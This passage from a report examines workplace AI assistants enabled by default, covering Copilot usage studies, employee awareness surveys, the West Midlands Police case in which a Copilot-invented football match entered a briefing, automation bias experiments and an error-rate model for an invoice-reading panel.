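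For the workers who won a licence, the AI appeared inside the email, meeting and document programs they already used, as it would after a software update. Nine out of ten tried it at least once. Weekly use peaked at 55% when people first got access, presumably because they were curious and some firms ran training sessions, then settled at just under 40%. Only 1.6% of the workers used Copilot every week.

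Use varied widely between firms. The average worker with a licence used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. In an office of 40 licensed workers, two or three people would use the assistant in a typical week at the lower rate, and 30 at the higher rate. A manager who knows only that the assistant is switched on can't tell how many staff use it.

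Dillon and colleagues then examined what predicted a worker's use of Copilot. The worker's firm accounted for 25.6% of the variation, the amount of email, meetings and document work they had before the experiment for 11.8%, and their industry for 4.5%. The researchers suspect that training and management made the difference between firms, but they could not observe either. Most of the variation was between people in the same firm, and the firm, past work habits and the share of colleagues with Copilot together accounted for less than 30% of the total variation.

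More recent evidence is consistent with this. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that people use generative AI across many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of workers have adopted it. Use also varies a lot among people who do very similar work.

Switching an assistant on for everybody does not mean that everybody will use it, at least when staff have to ask it for something. What the employer does afterwards probably matters a good deal. If nobody noticed the update, the employer is unlikely to do much, and use may then depend on which features each clerk happens to click on.

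### What access did to people's work

In the latest version of their paper, Dillon and colleagues estimate that workers given a Copilot licence spent 1.4 fewer hours a week on email, a reduction of 12%. That average includes people who didn't use it. For the 80% who were using it in the second half of the trial, the reduction was about two hours, or 17%.

A draft from May 2025 gave a much larger figure of 3.6 hours, or 31%, for regular users, defined as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Its method attributed the entire saving to that group, which overstates the regular users' saving if occasional users also saved some time. The later version divides a similar total among many more people, which seems to explain most of the difference.

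Average time in meetings did not change much, although workers used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an initial report on the same experiment when it covered 56 firms, found that meeting time fell significantly in some firms and rose significantly in as many others. The report suggests that this is because a team can use automatic note-taking either to finish its meetings sooner or to move more of its work into them. An employer that doesn't watch what happens after an update may not know which its own teams are doing.

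The email result does not measure the quality of the work, because the researchers did not see the content of any message or document. A clerk could save 1.4 hours by finding the important messages faster, or by reading summaries and missing what they left out, and the records would look the same in both cases. In the draft, regular users answered about as many email conversations as before, so they did not save time by not replying, but this does not show whether their replies were right.

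The experiment is an imperfect guide to an assistant that nobody chose. The firms volunteered, paid for their licences and were keen to try Copilot early. According to Microsoft's *AI Data Drop*, the licences went to workers drawn from a list of nominated users. These conditions would tend to raise use above what an unannounced update would produce. But today's models are far more capable than those of 2023 and 2024, and people are more used to them, which would raise use now.

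Licences were also scarcer in the experiment than they would be under a default. The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot, whereas a default gives it to the whole office on the same day. If people learn from each other how to use an assistant, or pick up each other's bad habits, the experiment would mostly have missed those effects. Three of the paper's four authors work for Microsoft Research, although not all their results favour Copilot, since people at one firm barely used it.

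### Help that nobody asked for

In that experiment, workers mostly had to type a request before Copilot did anything. Dillon and colleagues compared people with and without access to an assistant, so their results apply more readily to a feature that staff start by clicking a button than to a summary that appears automatically.

This makes the weekly usage figures hard to apply to AI that is on by default. When the software puts a summary above every long message, a clerk counts as using the AI each time she opens her email, whether or not she wanted to. Curiosity also matters less, because a summary keeps appearing after people lose interest in it, whereas some workers stopped asking Copilot for help once the novelty had gone. A supplier could truthfully report that nearly all the clerks see AI summaries every week, and the office would still not know how many rely on them instead of the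 messages.

A more informative experiment would vary only how the help arrives. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), a study of people writing essays with an AI assistant, comes closer to this. The assistant starts in a "Teach-me" mode, where it mostly responds with questions. A "Tell-me" mode, which gives direct answers, unlocks only after the person has written enough. In one recorded session, a participant discussed the evidence for a shorter working week with the assistant, typed a summary into the chat box, deleted it unsent and went back to the essay. Tell-me mode unlocked after 29 minutes, when the essay had reached 200 words and met the study's other criteria.

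But that study is about when help should come, and its participants were writing essays rather than processing invoices. Neither it nor the Copilot experiment compares unrequested help with requested help in office work, or an AI feature that is on by default with one that is off by default. The general research on defaults, and the evidence Sterz and colleagues discuss on how seeing a system's answer first sways people, suggest that clerks will rely more on output they didn't ask for, though how much more is a guess.

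The delay in the essay study resembles the remedy Sterz and colleagues mention. In the accounts office, the panel could stay closed until the clerk had typed in the amount from the invoice, and then show its own figure for comparison. She would have to open every invoice again, so the panel would save her much less time.

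## Do staff know the AI is on, and what would informed use require?

The clerks in the accounts office had no reason to think the panel that appeared beside their invoices was AI, because accounting programs were copying figures out of files long before generative AI existed. Informed use starts with knowing that a tool is AI, and questions about its data, its errors and the tasks it suits come after that. Large surveys of employees give only indirect evidence of whether staff know when a tool is AI.

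### What employees know about their employer's AI

Gallup, a polling company, regularly asks US employees whether their organisation has implemented AI technology or tools to improve its practices. Since the third quarter of 2025, the survey has included a "don't know" option. HR Dive reports that in the first results with that option, 37% said yes, 40% said no and 23% did not know.

The earlier version of the question offered only yes and no, which hid this uncertainty. In May 2025, 44% chose yes and 56% chose no. Between the two surveys, the share answering yes fell by 7 points and the share answering no fell by 16. Few employers are likely to have abandoned AI that summer, so much of the change probably came from people who had been guessing. The larger fall in "no" suggests that people who don't know whether their employer has AI more often assume that it hasn't. This inference is rough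 because real adoption was probably rising at the same time.

Awareness also varied with rank. Gallup found that 26% of non-managers did not know, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. Part-time, on-site and frontline staff were less certain too.

The share answering yes has since grown, to 41% in a February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*) and 47% in the second quarter (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). But one in five employees were still unsure.

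That figure is a poor measure of how many people use a bundled assistant without knowing it. The question is about what the organisation has done, and a clerk whose email program began summarising messages last month could honestly give any of the three answers. The supplier added the feature, so her employer did not set out to improve anything with AI. Another clerk might say yes because the firm has a chatbot, without realising that the invoice panel also uses AI.

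HR Dive quotes Gallup's suggestion that some employees use AI without knowing about their organisation's AI strategy. That is plausible, but Gallup inferred it by comparing the share who did not know with the share who used AI, and those could be different people. Asking people how often they use AI would also miss some use, because someone who takes an AI summary for ordinary software won't report it. Showing employees their own screens and asking which parts AI produced would be more informative.

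### A football match that never took place

Some people at West Midlands Police knew that a false statement had come from AI while the chief constable was telling Parliament that it had not. The force covers Birmingham, where Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, the city council's Safety Advisory Group decided on police advice that Maccabi's fans should not attend. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October, and the force gave it a written report supporting the ban.

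According to that report, Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. The chief inspector of constabulary confirmed in a letter to the Home Secretary that there was no such match (Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). The report came eight days after the original decision, so the invented match cannot have caused it. But Copilot had supplied other material. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), an inquiry report by MPs, traces some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam to a Copilot query. A police letter of 10 October, before the ban, contained questionable information that came partly from an AI search.

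An assistant chief constable told an ethics panel on 17 September 2025 that the force had already written a policy on access to Copilot and its permitted uses, according to minutes quoted by The JC, a Jewish newspaper in London. The force was still working out what training to offer, and he warned that training every officer would probably be very expensive. The committee's chair, Karen Bradley, later told the House of Commons that the force had been considering using AI but had not yet authorised it, according to *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of debates.

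MPs first asked about the West Ham match on 1 December. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he returned with a prepared note. The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him telling MPs, "We do not use AI." He said an officer had found nothing in the system that football officers use for reports of past matches, and had then googled the fixture. When Bradley asked whether that meant Google's AI function, Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search.

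He had also told the inspectorate that the force did not use AI for the report. But another interviewee at the force told Cooke that the match came from Copilot and was "an AI hallucination", a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.

Guildford learned this on Friday 9 January, while the force was preparing its response to the inspectorate, according to his 12 January letter to Bradley in Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026). In the letter, he corrected his evidence and wrote that he had honestly believed the earlier explanation and had relied on advice. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that nobody had told him before he gave evidence on 6 January, and concluded that he had not misled it intentionally. It also understood that people inside the force knew about the use of AI by that date. Guildford had had five weeks since the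 first question to find out, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

| Date | What the force told others | What people in the force knew |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2025 | The written report includes the West Ham match as a fact | Somebody had used Copilot in the research |
| 1 December 2025 | Guildford denies that the match came from an AI search | Guildford and his assistant chief constable had not been told about Copilot |
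| 6 January 2026 | Guildford says the match came from a Google search | Others in the force knew about Copilot, but he did not |
| 12 January 2026 | Guildford corrects his evidence in writing | He had known since 9 January |

Guildford retired soon afterwards. His acting successor turned Copilot off until the force had guidelines and better oversight, The JC reported. In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow.

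### What knowing about Copilot would have changed

The person who ran the search may well have known that Copilot was AI. That knowledge was lost when the statement went into a police report, where it looked like every other sentence. A label on the screen helps only the person looking at it. Guildford, the Safety Advisory Group and the MPs needed a note of the source beside the statement. A bookkeeper would need the same beside a figure that a clerk had copied from the invoice panel.

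Guildford's mistaken explanation would not have ruled out AI even if it had been right. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* notes that Google now puts AI overviews in its search results and Microsoft has added Copilot to its Edge browser to summarise pages. Someone who says "I just googled it" may therefore be describing an AI answer without realising it. The journal wrongly says that Guildford compiled the intelligence himself, but its point about search is correct, and Bradley asked him a good question.

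Knowing about the AI might not have stopped the false report. Some of the errors had nothing to do with Copilot. The report put the number of Dutch police in Amsterdam at 5,000, which Guildford called a professional assumption, while Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200. Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that confirmation bias had affected its assessment of the fans. As Bradley told the Commons, nobody had cross-checked the information, whether it came from AI or elsewhere. One call to the Metropolitan Police would have been enough to catch the error about the West Ham match. Knowing that a statement came from AI is useful mainly because it gives people a reason to check it.

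The case is also an imperfect example of a bundled assistant. British police forces get Copilot through a national Microsoft 365 agreement, according to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI*, but the staff member may have used the free Copilot chat that Microsoft offers to the public. That would make the case closer to shadow AI.

### What a label, a notice and training can supply

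An employer can inform staff through a label on the screen, a written notice or training. In the accounts office, they could supply different things:

| What the clerk needs to know | Label on the screen | Notice to staff | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| That AI produced the output | "AI summary" above the text, every time | A list of the AI features in each program | Practice in spotting them, and in marking AI text before passing it on |
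| What data it reads and where that goes | The documents behind this particular answer | Which mailboxes and folders it can search, how long the supplier keeps requests, and who can read them | What happens if somebody attaches the payroll file |
| How it fails | A general warning that it makes mistakes | Known faults, such as misread credit notes, and whom to tell about new ones | Real invoices with real errors in the panel |
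| Which tasks are off limits | A warning when someone starts one, if the product allows it | The list of tasks, with a name to ask | Borderline cases |

A label has to include the word "AI", because a clerk who sees only "Copilot" or "Gemini" above a message may not realise that the tool uses AI. Cooke thought it necessary to explain this about Copilot to the Home Secretary.

Staff can learn even less from a brand name about how a tool handles data. After the West Midlands case, Microsoft distinguished Microsoft 365 Copilot from the free chat, telling Sky News that 365 Copilot draws on the organisation's own data and can use only what the employee already has permission to open. *Police still using AI tool despite inaccurate evidence* (Harris, 2026) reports that some of the forces Sky News contacted said they used the chat product. An employee who knows only that her employer allows "Copilot"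 can't tell which rules apply to the file she is about to attach.

Kent Police's staff policy gives the kind of detail she would need. When someone attaches a document for Copilot to review, Copilot saves a copy in a folder in that person's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. The force keeps the copy for as long as its other OneDrive files. Few people would guess that this copy exists, but anyone who later has to delete a customer's records needs to know about it. The policy also explains that colleagues can't see what a person types into Copilot, but auditors can. A label has no room for these details, so a notice is the natural place for them.

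A general warning about errors would have been little help to the person searching for Maccabi's last match. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs that the national football system held no information about Maccabi playing in the UK. A member of staff then used Copilot, which produced a match. Training can teach people to recognise when the assistant gives an answer that the proper record lacks, and to check it before anyone uses it. In the accounts office, the equivalent would be the panel showing a due date for an invoice that doesn't have one.

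Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot provides citations so that people can verify its answers. Citations make checking quicker, but someone still has to open them. A notice that lists known faults also needs someone responsible for revising it whenever the supplier changes the model.

Only the employer can decide which tasks are off limits, because organisations set different limits for the same product. Harris found at least 21 English forces still using Copilot in February 2026. Eight of the UK forces that replied did not allow it in investigations. Cleveland Police left Copilot available but said the force did not use AI to form intelligence. Police Scotland was trialling it only for office work, such as finding information in personnel policies.

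The rule also has to be specific. The College of Policing forbids using Copilot to create, review or edit evidential material without specific approval, which is fairly easy to apply. Its broader principle, that AI can support decisions but does not replace professional judgement, is harder to apply. A detective who reads Copilot's view of a case and then agrees with it could sincerely claim to have followed the principle. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (October 2026) reported that the IOPC was investigating a senior Derbyshire officer over the use of Copilot in criminal cases. The allegation is unproven, but it concerns the boundary between supporting professional judgement and replacing it.

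### Whether anyone reads the notice

One objection is that staff won't read any of this. The office manager may not have opened the supplier's notice about the panel, and there is no reason to expect a clerk with a daily quota to be more diligent. West Midlands Police had a written policy by 17 September 2025, but AI material still went into the letter of 10 October and the report of 24 October. The staff member may never have seen the policy, which would support the objection.

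Gallup's results by rank are also consistent with this. If leaders know about AI and the people below them don't, the information probably isn't being passed down. The West Midlands had the opposite problem, with the chief constable among the last to hear about Copilot. A notice that only tells staff about the tool would not have prevented that, so staff also need a simple way to report that they used it and a reason to think that reporting it is safe.

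Training reaches people who ignore email, provided the employer makes time for it. It need not be as expensive as West Midlands Police feared. The College of Policing's Copilot course takes about ten minutes, so putting 40 clerks through something similar would use less than seven hours of staff time. The College's announcement describes what the course teaches but includes no results, so it doesn't show whether ten minutes is enough. West Yorkshire Police was expressing a hope when it told Sky News that its education and guidance "should avoid any issues". A record that every clerk completed a course would show only that they had clicked through it.

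The objection applies most to an employer that sends one email and considers its staff informed. A notice can still help, because a clerk who ignores it on Monday can look up the credit-note problem on Thursday, and one careful reader can tell the others. Facts that staff need while working, such as that the panel is AI, belong on the screen, though people will probably stop noticing a label they see 50 times a day.

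An office can easily check whether its notice worked. A week after sending it, the manager could ask each of five clerks to point to everything on the screen that AI produced, name one thing it gets wrong, and say whom they would tell about a new mistake. If three of them don't point to the invoice panel, a short demonstration at their desks is likely to help more than a second email.

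## Do people catch the assistant's errors in routine clerical work?

A clerk who has read the notice knows that the invoice panel is AI and that it misreads credit notes. She still has to spot one wrong amount among many correct ones while meeting a quota. In the experiment closest to her job, people caught about four in five simple misreadings, but fewer than a third of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules behind the figures.

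### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output instead of checking it, leads to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on wrong output, such as paying a credit note because the panel showed it as a bill. An *omission error* is missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, the clerk might make a payment because the summary of a client's long email left out the request to hold it.

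Omission errors take more work to prevent. The clerk can check an amount against one line of the invoice, but to find out what a summary has left out, she has to read the whole email, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing.

Researchers also find commission errors easier to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a common measure, the number of cases where a person first gives the right answer and then switches to the system's wrong one. This measure can't count omissions, because the system has made no suggestion for the person to switch to. Most available figures therefore cover commission errors and are a poor guide to how often clerks miss something a summary left out.

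People can also trust a machine too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are often the cause. If the panel marks ten ordinary invoices as suspicious, the clerk may well ignore the eleventh warning, even if it is correct.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose the clerk takes 30 seconds to open an invoice and compare the amount. If the panel is wrong on one invoice in 50, she finds an error for every 25 minutes of checking. If the supplier installs a better model that is wrong on one in 500, she finds one for every four hours or so. Checking now looks like a waste of time to her, although each error she misses costs the client as much as before.

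*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

The clerk also gets no hint about which invoices to open. A wrong amount appears in the same place and typeface as a right one, and is usually believable. Tiredness makes errors even harder to catch. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report that when people search through text or images, fatigue can lead them to look only at what the AI has highlighted.

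*Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research on time pressure as inconclusive and suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. A lower quota might therefore help the clerks less than they hope.

### Checking figures against company tables

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people in the United States a task much like checking the invoice panel. Each person saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure for a certain year and type of emissions, "according to the AI", and the person had to say whether it was correct. People could check every figure against the table below it, and the rules for what counted were at the bottom of the screen.

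No AI was involved. The researchers wrote the readings themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. This let them control where the errors fell. They also varied three conditions at random:

- The first three readings were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a reading, while the others only had to reject it.
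- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong readings.

People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of readings with a slip in the number itself, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those that gave a real figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of readings that broke one of the rules about what to count.

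A misread credit note probably belongs with the last type. The amount in the panel matches the amount on the page, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. The clerk has to notice that the page is a refund. She knows credit notes far better than an online worker knows emissions rules, so she would probably do better than 31%.

People spent about as long on wrong readings as on right ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds. It is unclear whether more time would have helped. Time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated in the raw data, but after Beck and colleagues adjusted for people's backgrounds and attitudes, slower people caught more errors and also rejected more readings that were right.

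### The effect of having to type a correction

People who had to type the correct figure accepted more of the wrong readings, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The extra typing made them less willing to reject any reading, right or wrong, so they also raised fewer false objections. The accuracy score counts missed errors and false objections equally.

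The false objections must have fallen by more than the missed errors rose. With four wrong readings and three right ones, if people had accepted, say, 3 percentage points more of the wrong readings, they would have had to reject nearly 9 points fewer of the right ones for accuracy to rise by 2 points. When the statistical model adjusts for people's backgrounds, the difference in accuracy disappears but the drop in corrections remains. The safest conclusion is therefore that the extra work left accuracy about the same and made people object less.

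In the accounts office, a needless objection usually leads only to a second look at an invoice, but a missed error can lead to a wrong payment. Many products make it easier to accept a suggestion than to correct it, as the invoice panel would if the clerk could accept an amount with one click but had to retype it to change it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the readings and another correct them. A small office could approximate this with a "looks wrong" button that sends the invoice to a colleague, though the experiment did not test this.

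### Sceptics, bonuses and first impressions

About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitude to AI a week earlier. Sceptics were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong readings, although they also rejected more correct ones. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity.

The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so careful people may just tend to be sceptical. If so, telling clerks to distrust the panel would not make them careful. An office could still use the result, because a clerk who has complained about the panel since it appeared may be the right person to do the spot checks.

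The bonus made no meaningful difference. It was small, and 90% of participants could not win it. Beck and colleagues also suspect that participants were already trying hard, since some wrote to say how interested they were. A clerk who could lose her job over a wrong payment has a much stronger incentive, and the experiment did not test the effect of one that strong.

More surprisingly, early errors made no difference either. People who saw three wrong readings in a row trusted later ones about as much as people who had seen three right ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, cites research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped how people used it later. The experiment took about ten minutes, which may have been too short for people to form a settled opinion. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that the clerks will become careful once the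 panel's errors have embarrassed them a few times.

### How far the result carries over to an office

More than half of the scored readings in this experiment were wrong. An accounts office would stop using a panel that bad within a day or two. If the review by Lyell and Coiera is a fair guide, people would probably catch a smaller share of the errors from a panel that is wrong on one invoice in 50. The catch rates of 77% and 82% may therefore be too high for an office that has had an accurate panel for months.

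The experiment also had no group that read the tables without AI figures, so it shows how many errors people catch but can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes without the AI.

The University of Washington (2025) reports on an experiment in which people chose between job applicants. They showed little bias without AI suggestions, but when a simulated AI made severely biased recommendations, they followed them around 90% of the time. Choosing an applicant leaves much more room for opinion than reading an amount off an invoice, so clerks shouldn't be expected to accept 90% of the assistant's errors.

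### Managers checking an "AI employee"

Some companies give their AI a name and a job title. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether this changes how carefully managers check its work. Their example is an imaginary accounts system called Heath Ledger, which reads the supplier, amount and due date from each invoice and prepares it for approval. Heath Ledger does much the same job as the panel, but it appears on the finance team's org chart and has monthly performance reviews.

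The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About a week later, 857 of them took part in the experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but a third of the managers were told they had drafted them with an AI tool, a third that ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, had written them, and a third that a human employee called Alex had.

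On average, the label made no detectable difference to how well the managers checked. Those in the AI tool group caught about 41% of the errors, and the other two groups did about as well. That figure may be the most useful one in the study for the accounts office, because these were mostly senior people doing a timed check of the kind of document they review at work, and they missed more than half of the errors.

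The label did matter among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on an organisation chart (23% of those surveyed). The table gives the results for this subgroup.

| Managers whose companies list AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" label | Change with the "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|
| Error-catching score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | down 0.07 (16%) |
| Share of planted errors caught | 37% | down 7 points |
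| Asked for another review when a needless request had a cost | 50% | up 22 points (44%) |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | up 8 points |

The error-catching score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her flags that marked real errors, so she could not raise it by flagging everything.

The subgroup result is best treated as provisional. If the 23% holds for the people who came back, each label had only about 60 such managers, and an effect found in one subgroup when there is none overall is more likely to be chance than an effect found in the whole sample. The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using it, while those in the ALEX-3 group read that it had been in the team for six months. That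 probably does not explain the drop, because the human Alex was also said to have been there for six months, and managers checked his work no less well. Wiles and colleagues also looked for the same pattern among large firms, technology firms and daily AI users, and did not find it.

The extra requests for review were often sensible. The researchers rewarded managers who asked for a review after catching fewer than half of the errors, and penalised those who asked after catching more. By that rule, the "AI employee" label led managers in this subgroup to make the right choice more often. In a 40-person office, however, the second reviewer would be another clerk with a quota.

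News coverage mostly left out the subgroup. Fortune (2026) reported that people found fewer errors when they thought an AI employee had written the document, as if this applied to all participants. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% drop and mentions only the study of more than 1,200 managers. The consultancy's research institute employs three of the study's four authors.

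An assistant added by a software update isn't on any organisation chart, so the clerks' office resembles the companies where the label made no difference. That could change if the supplier renamed the panel a "teammate" and the office manager accepted the name.

### Whether expertise protects people

Many studies of automation bias use people who have no stake in the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise, but on tasks outside their normal work. Three gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias all gave experts realistic tasks.

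These groups add up to ten studies with automation bias instead of nine, so the review contains an error, but one study more or less would not change the pattern. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that online workers want to finish quickly and have no reason to check properly. If so, the results from Beck and colleagues, who also recruited online workers, may be too pessimistic about clerks who know their suppliers and will have to deal with the complaints. But a clerk with a daily quota also has a reason to finish quickly, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

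In one experiment, experience helped radiologists resist an AI's errors, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes the experiment, by Dratsch and co-authors, in which 27 radiologists read 40 sets of mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

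Labeling advice as AI-generated may not help much either. The same source describes an experiment by Gaube and co-authors, who gave people medical advice written by humans and told some of them it came from an AI. Wrong advice made people less accurate whether or not they believed it came from an AI.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues found less automation bias among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, than among 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then heard from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

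In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

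Both groups were much more likely to ignore good advice. They stuck to a wrong answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of all trials. Some may have distrusted the AI, while others may have been confident in their first answer.

The cadets also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they read that it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. The public made almost no distinction. This suggests that people can learn to use information about a system's reliability if they have it, but the accounts clerks got none with the panel.

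It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from training. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made far more people familiar with AI's mistakes. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. The adjustment should remove some of that advantage, but probably not all.

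Everyone in this study answered before seeing the advice, which may partly explain why both groups followed wrong advice much less often than the radiologists seem to have done. The clerks, however, usually see the panel's amount first.

### Changing what the clerk sees

The best-supported remedy is to ask people to decide before they see the suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and Ziadeh and Knoche report that it can lead to more appropriate use of AI and more accurate decisions. If the invoice panel stayed closed until the clerk had typed in the amount, the software could compare her figure with the suggested one and interrupt her only when they differed, so tiredness would no longer make her miss a misread digit.

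To keep some of the time that the panel saves, the office could limit this step to credit notes and large invoices, where a mistake is expensive. The clerk would also have to record the type of document as well as the amount, because if she types 300 from a credit note and the panel shows 300 as a bill, the figures match and the software gives no warning.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A panel that shows a picture of the invoice, with a box around the amount and the heading "Credit note" visible, would let the clerk check in a second or two. A sentence saying that the panel had identified the total due would sound reassuring but give her nothing to check. In email summaries, links to the original sentences help readers check what the summary includes, but not notice what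 it leaves out.

Another approach is *selective prediction*, in which the system gives no answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm overall but led people to miss more real problems (false negatives). In the invoice panel, a blank field would probably work well, because the clerk can't pay without an amount and has to open the invoice. Giving no answer would be riskier in a tool that warns about suspicious invoices, because the clerk may take the silence to mean that the invoice is fine.

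The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggests helping people form accurate expectations of a system. For the clerks, this would mean knowing how often the panel is wrong on their own invoices, by type of document. The office has to collect those figures itself. The supplier would have to make most of the remedies that involve changing the screen, because an administrator usually can't redesign the panel.

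### How many errors reach the ledger

The number of errors that get through depends on how often the panel is wrong and on how many of its errors the clerks miss:

*errors left in a year = invoices a day × working days × share the panel gets wrong × share of those errors the clerks miss*

The figures below are assumptions for illustration. The office handles 50,000 invoices a year (200 a day for 250 days). Without the panel, clerks record the wrong amount on 0.5% of invoices. With the panel, they correct every error they notice and add none of their own.

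| Situation | Amounts the panel gets wrong | Share of those the clerks miss | Errors left a day | Errors left a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No panel | – | – | 1.0 | 250 |
| First panel, careful checking | 4% | 10% | 0.8 | 200 |
| Better panel, equally careful checking | 2% | 10% | 0.4 | 100 |
| Better panel, relaxed checking | 2% | 50% | 2.0 | 500 |
| Much better panel, no checking | 0.4% | 100% | 0.8 | 200 |

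The better panel makes half as many mistakes as the first panel. If the clerks check as carefully as before, half as many errors get through. But if they come to trust it and miss half of its mistakes, the office ends up with 500 errors a year, two and a half times as many as with the first panel and twice as many as with no panel.

To do no worse than they would unaided, the clerks can miss at most a certain share of the panel's mistakes, equal to the unaided error rate divided by the panel's error rate. For the better panel, that limit is 0.5% divided by 2%, or a quarter of its mistakes. The online workers in the emissions experiment would have stayed just within this limit for figures taken from the wrong column, but far exceeded it for errors that depended on the rules.

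The last row of the table is a fair argument against checking everything. Once the panel is wrong less often than an unaided clerk, the office has fewer errors even if nobody checks. Today's best models may well have reached that point on clean, printed invoices. If so, an office that made its clerks open all 50,000 invoices would pay a lot to find 200 mistakes.

But the same number of errors can do more damage when they come from a machine. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's own errors were fairly random, while errors in work that started from a machine's suggestions followed more of a pattern. All 200 errors could be on credit notes. If a clerk pays a $300 credit note as a bill, the client is $600 worse off, because it has paid $300 instead of deducting $300. The pattern also makes these errors easier to prevent. If credit notes are 2% of the office's documents,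 checking every one means opening four a day.

The calculation also assumes that clerks never change a right amount to a wrong one, but people do reject correct output. In the emissions experiment, one reading was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it. If the clerks changed 0.5% of the right amounts from the better panel to wrong ones, they would add 245 errors a year, more than twice as many as careful checking let through.

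An office can estimate its own error rate by comparing a random sample of ledger entries with the original invoices, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 500 of 50,000 entries are wrong, a sample of 100 has a better than one in three chance of containing no errors. With a sample of 300, the chance is about one in twenty.

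## What can administrators see, limit and switch off?

Suppose a sample of 300 ledger entries shows that the invoice panel misreads most credit notes. The office manager wants to switch the panel off for credit notes and keep it for ordinary invoices, but she probably won't find a setting for that. Google and Microsoft mostly arrange their controls by program, user and file, not by task. The controls come in several layers, and each leaves something running.

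| Layer | What somebody can decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Whether the assistant's own app is on a computer | The same assistant inside email and other programs |
| Features | Which programs show the assistant | What people can ask about from another program |
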